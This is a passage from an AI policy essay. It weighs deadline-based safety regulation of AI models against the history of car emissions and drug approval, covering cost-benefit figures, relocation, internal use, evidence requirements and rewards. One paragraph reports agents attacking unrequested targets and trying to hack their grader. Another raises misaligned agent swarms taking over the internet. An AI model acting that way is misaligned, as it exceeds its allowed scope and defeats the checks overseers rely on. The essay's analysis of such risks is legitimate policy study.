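B covers only what the new models would add to the existing ones, which stay on sale. If B is, for example, $200 billion and q is 50 percent, refusing is better when H exceeds $100 billion. The table assumes that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| Added chance of catastrophe during the year | H | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 billion | Grant the delay |
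| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Grant the delay |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 20 | $500 billion | Refuse |

People who think the catastrophe could be human extinction would put the loss far higher. If the loss were a hundred times as great, the break-even chance would be 1 in 10,000. People who think such an event very unlikely would reach the same conclusion as Leventhal. B also includes losses that are hard to express in money, such as delays to cures. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

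On these figures, the risk of moderate damage would not usually justify refusing the delay. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, that event alone would justify refusing the delay only if the delay made it at least 33 percentage points more likely. But Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve.

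His fear came from a real incident, which *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) also addressed. In the incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

The formula assumes that refusal removes the whole danger. If half the danger would still come from developers the rule doesn't cover, the break-even chance in the table doubles to 1 in 50. The formula also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal in three months, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe risks, once they materialise, may create conditions that are hard to escape.

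The right decision therefore depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can yet measure. A regulator has more room to compromise on the misuse rule. It could set an interim limit of ten jailbreaks for the extra year, as EPA set interim limits in 1973.

### Relocation and internal use

Strict rules might drive developers abroad, and Carpenter and Ezell expect that looser rules could attract laboratories and data centres. The exhaust limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, wherever it was made, and an AI rule could likewise cover every model sold there. Countries also do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation, for example, was once less strict than American regulation but moved towards it. But a dangerous model could do damage anywhere, whereas a dirty car in another country does not pollute Los Angeles, so restricting access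 to the American market gives a regulator less control over AI than over cars.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds little support for the claim that safety oversight must make a country less competitive. It cites environmental cases as proof that performance standards produce breakthroughs. The catalytic converter supports this claim, but California's early electric car quota and the lead smelters do not.

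A more serious problem is that developers also use their most capable models internally. In its report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from outside use of misaligned models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A rule that applies only at release would therefore miss much of the danger and might encourage a developer to keep an unproven model for its own research.

ARI (2026) proposes giving the federal government regular, confidential information about internally used models and the automation of AI research. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before large training runs, which computing providers could help detect. Such a requirement would close the gap, but a mistaken refusal would do more harm, because researchers could not study a model that nobody had been allowed to train.

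### Paperwork and provable safety

Requiring companies to produce evidence may mainly produce documents. METR found Anthropic's 186-page August report far from adequate on misalignment. Drug companies also neglect some of their duties, despite decades of practice. They promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

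Cotra thinks it is too early to discuss verification because the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and what companies are doing about it. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of this evidence as possible, so that competitors could try each other's methods and independent scientists could judge whether the investigators did a good job. A law could require this disclosure now, since companies would only have to disclose what they know, rather than reach a particular conclusion. Companies would still demand redactions to protect trade secrets.

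The duty may also draw researchers towards whatever they can prove. A manager facing the misalignment rule would sensibly pay for the kind of evidence that reviewers accept, even if other research would make the model safer. The 1975 deadline may have had a similar effect by favouring catalytic converters over new engines. A regulator can reduce the problem by accepting several kinds of evidence, but researchers will still focus disproportionately on any test a company must pass to sell its product.

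### Rewards instead of a duty

In an AI Frontiers essay on "catalytic regulation", the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes rewarding safety work instead of compelling it. Developers would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get them for buying certified systems. Companies that led on safety would get priority for government contracts, and a few would receive a presidential medal.

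Arbel bases the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for working on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. He argues that AI developers have plenty of money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1 or 2 percent.

Rewards suit a problem with no known solution, because a company can fail to solve it without having to close, and a regulator never has to decide whether to enforce an impossible deadline. But most rewards also require a way to measure safety. A company claiming Arbel's research credit would have to show that its work was really about safety, and he concedes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A prize needs a criterion for winning, and a certificate for customers needs a standard. Research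 grants require the least agreement on measurement, since reviewers can fund a promising idea before anyone knows how to score the result.

Governments can also offer rewards first and impose a duty later, which is roughly what Arbel recommends. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similarly gradual history for drugs. From 1906 the US government could remove bad drugs from the market. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. These changes depended heavily on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Critics of AI developers would object that half a century is too long to wait.

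### How to design the duty

The crash-test dummy and the particulate exception both suggest setting a deadline for a way to measure safety before setting one for safety itself. In the first year, for example, the regulator could require developers to publish their evidence and give outside laboratories access to their models. In the second, several laboratories could test the same models, including some with deliberately planted faults, and compare results. The regulator would set a binding limit only once the laboratories mostly agreed. Anthropic's dated target for finding jailbreaks shows that a deadline for a test can work when the developer has something to compare the result with.

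This plan needs a fallback because a measure of misalignment may not be developed. Diesel cars had no soot limit until the 1982 model year. Until the measure exists, a law could require the best existing safeguards or limit how quickly developers scale up their models. Neither would prove a model safe, but developers would have less to gain from stalling work on measurement.

Once a limit exists, it should tighten in stages, with a review before companies have to commit. The misuse rule could allow ten jailbreaks in 2028, five in 2029 and two in 2030. It could also apply first to the products that could do the most harm, much as EPA required converters in California first.

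A noncompliance penalty could work for small shortfalls under the misuse rule. A developer whose model had three or four jailbreaks in 2030 might pay a fee higher than the cost of fixing them, while a model with more than five could not be sold. The misalignment rule has nothing comparable to count and charge for, and no company could pay for the damage if it wrongly judged its model to be aligned, so delaying the release is the only sensible penalty.

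The law also has to protect the companies that comply first, which EPA failed to do when it introduced a penalty for Navistar late in the process. An AI regulator should publish its fees and the conditions for any delay at the start, and should not relax the limit to suit the slowest developer. It should keep to the published schedule even when one company progresses faster than expected, or developers will learn to hide their progress.

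Tradable credits, which helped Tesla, would be a poor way to reward companies that lead on AI safety. Exhaust from different cars mixes in the same air, so one clean car can make up for a dirty one. But an attacker can choose the weakest AI model, and another company's better safeguards don't make that model safer. Arbel's suggestion of licensing patented safety methods at modest royalties fits better, because the inventor earns money while its competitors' models become safer too.
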